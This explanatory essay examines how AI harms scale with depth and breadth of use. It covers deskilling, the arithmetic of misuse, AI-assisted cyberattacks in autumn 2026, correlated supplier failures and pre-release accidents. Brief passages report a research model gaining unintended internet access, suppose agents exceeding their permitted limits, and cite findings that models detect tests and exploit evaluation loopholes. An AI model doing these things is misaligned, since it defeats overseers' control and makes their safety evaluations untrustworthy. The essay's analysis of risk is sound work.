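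Loss of skill depends more on how heavily people use AI than on how many people use it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. The study did not assign the tool at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. If the loss is real, it would hurt patients mainly when the tool was unavailable. A person who asks a chatbot two questions a week would lose little skill this way.

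In 2026 most people who use AI at work use it lightly, so loss of skill is probably concentrated in programming and a few other jobs. The risk would be much larger if workers everywhere used AI as heavily as people at the AI companies do.

### Misuse needs only a few hostile users

Deliberate misuse differs from ordinary mistakes because one hostile user can be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that each user of a capable model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting serious misuse and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed by the model's ordinary mistakes. With N users, the chance of at least one misuse attempt is 1 - (1 - 0.00001)^N.

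| Users | People harmed by ordinary mistakes (average) | Attempts at misuse (average) | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

If the number of users falls from ten million to one million, ordinary mistakes cause 1,000 harms instead of 10,000, but at least one attempt at misuse remains almost certain. Even with 100,000 users, the chance of an attempt is 63 percent. Niche use therefore reduces ordinary harm in proportion to the number of users, but makes misuse unlikely only when the niche is very small.

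This matters most for misuse in which a single success would be catastrophic. For credit card fraud, the number of attempts matters more than whether anyone tries, and that number does fall in proportion to the number of users.

Most attempts also fail. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the chance of at least one success among a million users is 9.5 percent, the same as the chance of at least one attempt among 10,000 users. Defences that stop 99 percent of attempts would therefore reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of users a hundredfold, without taking the model away from anyone.

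The example's weakest point is its assumption that every user is equally likely to be hostile. A developer that gives a model to 100 vetted hospitals has chosen unusually safe users, while people who look for a hacking tool on a criminal forum are unusually dangerous. If 50 people download such a tool and each has a one in ten chance of attacking somebody, the chance of at least one attack is 99.5 percent, about the same as with half a million ordinary users.

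### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The clearest recent evidence of misuse comes from computer crime. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the agency gave no count. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers used no new weaknesses.

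The change was recent. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

Japan has the best figures on personal data leaks because its privacy regulator requires companies to report them within three to five days. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), the regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, or about five times as many per day. It received 2,094 reports from April to mid-October, far more than the 1,256 in the whole previous year. The leaks exposed the data of a cumulative 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, because many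 people were victims more than once. The true figure could be higher because the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

The Japanese figures count breaches, and nobody has established how many involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, reports only that people think AI tools contributed to many of them. The reporting rule was the same in September and October, so a rule change can't explain the jump, but one unusually active group of criminals could explain part of it.

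The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on December 5 of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they attacked. An earlier FBI warning listed more targets, including banks, hospitals, law firms and semiconductor makers.

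Four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. Some of the victims were small or medium-sized companies. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially as companies reported the attacks voluntarily and those that easily fended one off had less reason to do so.

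Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) is consistent with this. It surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms in several countries about breaches in October. Most reported dramatic increases, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent. These firms profit when customers worry about attacks, but they were also turning customers away, which they seem unlikely to have made up.

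The victims included people who had nothing to do with AI. In the last week of October, a Japanese life insurer, a discount retailer, a restaurant chain, an airline and a university hospital all reported possible leaks of personal data, which could expose customers who had never used a chatbot. The attackers were probably a very small share of the people with access to capable models, so they would have barely shown up in a survey of AI use.

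### Late adopters

In May 2025, before the surge, the NCSC predicted that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that were more vulnerable. As a hypothetical example of how this divide could open, suppose a firm used to face one serious attack a year, with a 5 percent chance of success. AI then makes attacks so cheap that the firm faces ten a year. If it improves its defences so that only 0.5 percent of attacks succeed, it is as safe as before, with an average of 0.05 breaches a year. If it changes nothing, it averages 0.5 breaches a year, and its chance of at least one rises from 5 to 40 percent.

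The firm that changed nothing may not use AI at all. If its managers judged its risk by how much AI it uses, they would conclude that AI had not affected them.

Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have particularly weak defences. Attackers recently locked 37 machines at one British school to demand a ransom (Ofonagoro, 2026, *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*). The headline calls the attack AI-assisted, but the security company Bitdefender found only signs of possible AI use.

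Help after an attack is also in short supply. The Israeli security firm Sygnia told Reuters that on October 29 it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. When experts are this scarce, large firms with existing contracts are likely to get help first, and a small firm that has never needed an expert may have to wait.

The same problem exists between countries. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls adoption "rapid, though highly uneven", and it is still low in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use protects people in those regions from some bad advice and emotional reliance on AI, but not from attackers abroad, and it may leave them with fewer people who know how to use AI for defence. Poverty probably explains weak defences better than low AI use does, since a ministry that can't afford to replace old computers would be an easy target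 whether or not its staff used AI.

### Many organisations, one supplier

When important systems rely on the same few AI models, they can fail at the same time, a risk that average failure rates don't show. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If every hospital has a different system and the failures are independent, one hospital a year fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the hospitals use the same system and its faults affect them all at once, the average is still one failure per year, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 100 fail together, leaving no nearby hospital able to take the patients.

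Splitting the hospitals between two independent systems would cut the chance that they all fail from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but raise the chance that at least half of them fail from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether half the hospitals could cope without the other half.

Shared software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Reuters reports that on October 21, 2026, governments in Europe took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a November 13 cyberattack on KARTE, a Japanese information distribution service, led to breaches affecting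 about 2,200 companies. Breaches through such suppliers had stayed below ten a month until the summer and reached 52 in November.

None of these cases involved the failure of a shared AI model, so they are evidence by analogy. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, warned in 2024 that financial firms could fail or react to markets in the same way because they depend on a few AI suppliers and use similar models. The analogy is reasonable because few companies build the most capable models, and organisations that buy different products may unknowingly depend on the same model.

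The number of ordinary users hardly affects how much damage an AI outage could do. An hour-long failure of a model that only 40 electricity grid operators use, but can no longer manage without, could do far more damage than a day-long outage of a chatbot that a billion people consult now and then, which might do little.

### Before release

Some accidents can happen before a capability spreads. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The number of customers using that model would not have indicated the risk.

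The risk a model poses before release depends on how capable it is, how much work its developer gives it and how well the developer contains it. AI companies are the heaviest users of their own models, so this risk can grow quickly while public use stays flat. If an agent stepped outside its permitted limits once in a million hours of work, a laboratory running agents for 10,000 hours a year would see this about once a century, while one running them for ten million hours a year would see it ten times a year.

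Pre-release tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures are voluntary.

Holding a model back keeps it from hostile members of the public. But if the developer uses the model for months before releasing it, there is more time for an internal accident to happen.

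### Avoid, defend, remedy

If risks depend on different things, no single measure will reduce them all. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to sort the options by tracing harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further effects.

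Measures aimed at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who can get them. Examples are training a model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it in stages. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying. They call measures aimed at the last three steps adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the damage from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation can work at three points:

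- Avoiding makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example by credibly threatening to punish it.
- Defending makes harmful use less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.
- Remedying limits the damage after an initial success, for example with backup systems, rapid repairs or compensation.

For election manipulation, they suggest criminalising interference to avoid it, using public awareness campaigns and tools that detect AI-generated content to defend against it, and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election to remedy it. They offer these measures as examples and do not claim that any of them would work.

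Bernardi and colleagues begin their argument for adaptation with the falling cost of training AI models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues conclude, as Toner does, that controls on a fixed level of ability would have to cover ever smaller developers, perhaps eventually individuals. Restricted models can also leak. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and somebody put it online a week later.

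Restricting a capability also reduces its benefits. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it would hinder students and vaccine researchers too. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, comparing restrictions to cutting carbon emissions and adaptation to building flood defences. Society has adapted to other technologies. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

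The framework shows where adaptation was weakest in the autumn of 2026. The FBI announced no arrests with its December warning, so there is little sign that the threat of punishment deterred attackers. The NCSC thought that ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so defence was possible but many organisations had neglected it. Deterrence and defence had already failed for the victims Sygnia turned away, and there weren't enough specialists to provide a remedy. Training more incident responders would take longer than publishing advice, but it would help with all kinds of attacks, including those that don't use AI.

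The framework fits misuse better than slower harms. A break-in causes a clear initial harm, whereas a doctor's skill may fade over years with no event to defend against. The framework also offers outsiders little protection against accidents before release, because only the developer controls the model then. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that escapes control may have no user. Protection against these accidents has to come mostly from how the developer builds and contains its models, and from laws that require it to do so carefully.

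### Assumptions that the end states overturn

Estimates of AI risk usually include an assumption, often unstated, about how far AI will spread. Each of the four possible end states for a capability would make a different assumption wrong.

| End state | Tempting assumption | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wide and deep, like electricity | Failures happen one at a time, and people can go back to the old way of working | Many systems share a few models, and the old skills and staff have gone |
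| Wide and shallow, like the microwave oven | Light use does little harm | Rare harms add up across a billion people, and hostile people have access too |
| Narrow and deep, like hybrid corn | A niche technology is a safe one | A few operators can affect millions of people who never use it |
| Abandoned, like Concorde | The danger ends when people stop using it | Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and neglected software may keep running |

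The most dangerous of these assumptions is probably that a niche technology is safe, because it gives regulators a reason to focus on other technologies. Nuclear weapons are a niche technology that only nine countries have. Less dramatic systems can also affect many people besides their operators. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated method, known as Robodebt, to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. The method simply averaged incomes, without AI, and only one government used it. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 470,000 wrongly issued debts.

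Wide and shallow use causes the opposite mistake. A regulator could see that the typical person spends a few minutes a week with a chatbot, conclude that it matters little, and overlook the 0.15 percent who become attached to it and the much smaller number who want to use it for a crime.

Estimates based on past accidents become less useful when AI is used widely and deeply. Those accidents happened while people could still do the work without AI, so each was easier to contain than a similar failure would be later. For example, a faulty loan-approval model slows a bank's lending for a week if staff can approve loans by hand, but stops it if the bank has dismissed those staff.

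Abandoning a capability would remove most harms from its everyday use, but might barely reduce misuse. If companies stopped selling AI hacking tools to security teams because few bought them, criminals could keep running the copies they had. Defenders would then have less practice with the technology than attackers.

### Does wide use also spread defence?

Many technologists argue that wide use of AI makes society safer because defenders get the same tools as attackers, and more people learn where the tools go wrong. The history of fuzzers, the automated tools for finding software flaws, supports this to some extent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders had an advantage in using fuzzers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

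The NCSC made a similar argument in its annual review in November. It expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The British government has tested this on its own networks. According to Martin, a four-week pilot using frontier AI to look for weaknesses grew into a longer project and found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. The government has also allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for flaws in the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. In October, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws.

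The review also warned that this advantage "is not a given". An attacker has to find one flaw, while a defender has to find it, fix it and install the fix on every machine. Defenders also have to avoid breaking their own systems, so they can't let an agent act on them unchecked. The introduction to the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, has warned that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The evidence from autumn 2026 fits that warning, though a few months of attacks can't show who will benefit more over ten years.

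Rare faults in a model tend to appear sooner when more people use it. Suppose a fault harms someone in one conversation out of a million. It takes about three million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day, that takes 300 days. With a million such users, it takes about seven hours.

But wide use also puts more people at risk while the developer fixes the fault. If the fix takes a week, the million users will have another 70 million conversations, and about 70 more people will be harmed. The 1,000 users would have 70,000 conversations in that week, probably with no further harm. Finding a fault 300 days sooner is worth 70 more cases if the fault is only irritating. But if it could kill, a developer would do better to release the model in stages, so that early users reveal the fault while there are still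 few of them.

Sharing one model can also speed up repairs, since a single update protects every organisation that uses it. That advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault before it does serious damage, and on the update being sound, unlike CrowdStrike's.
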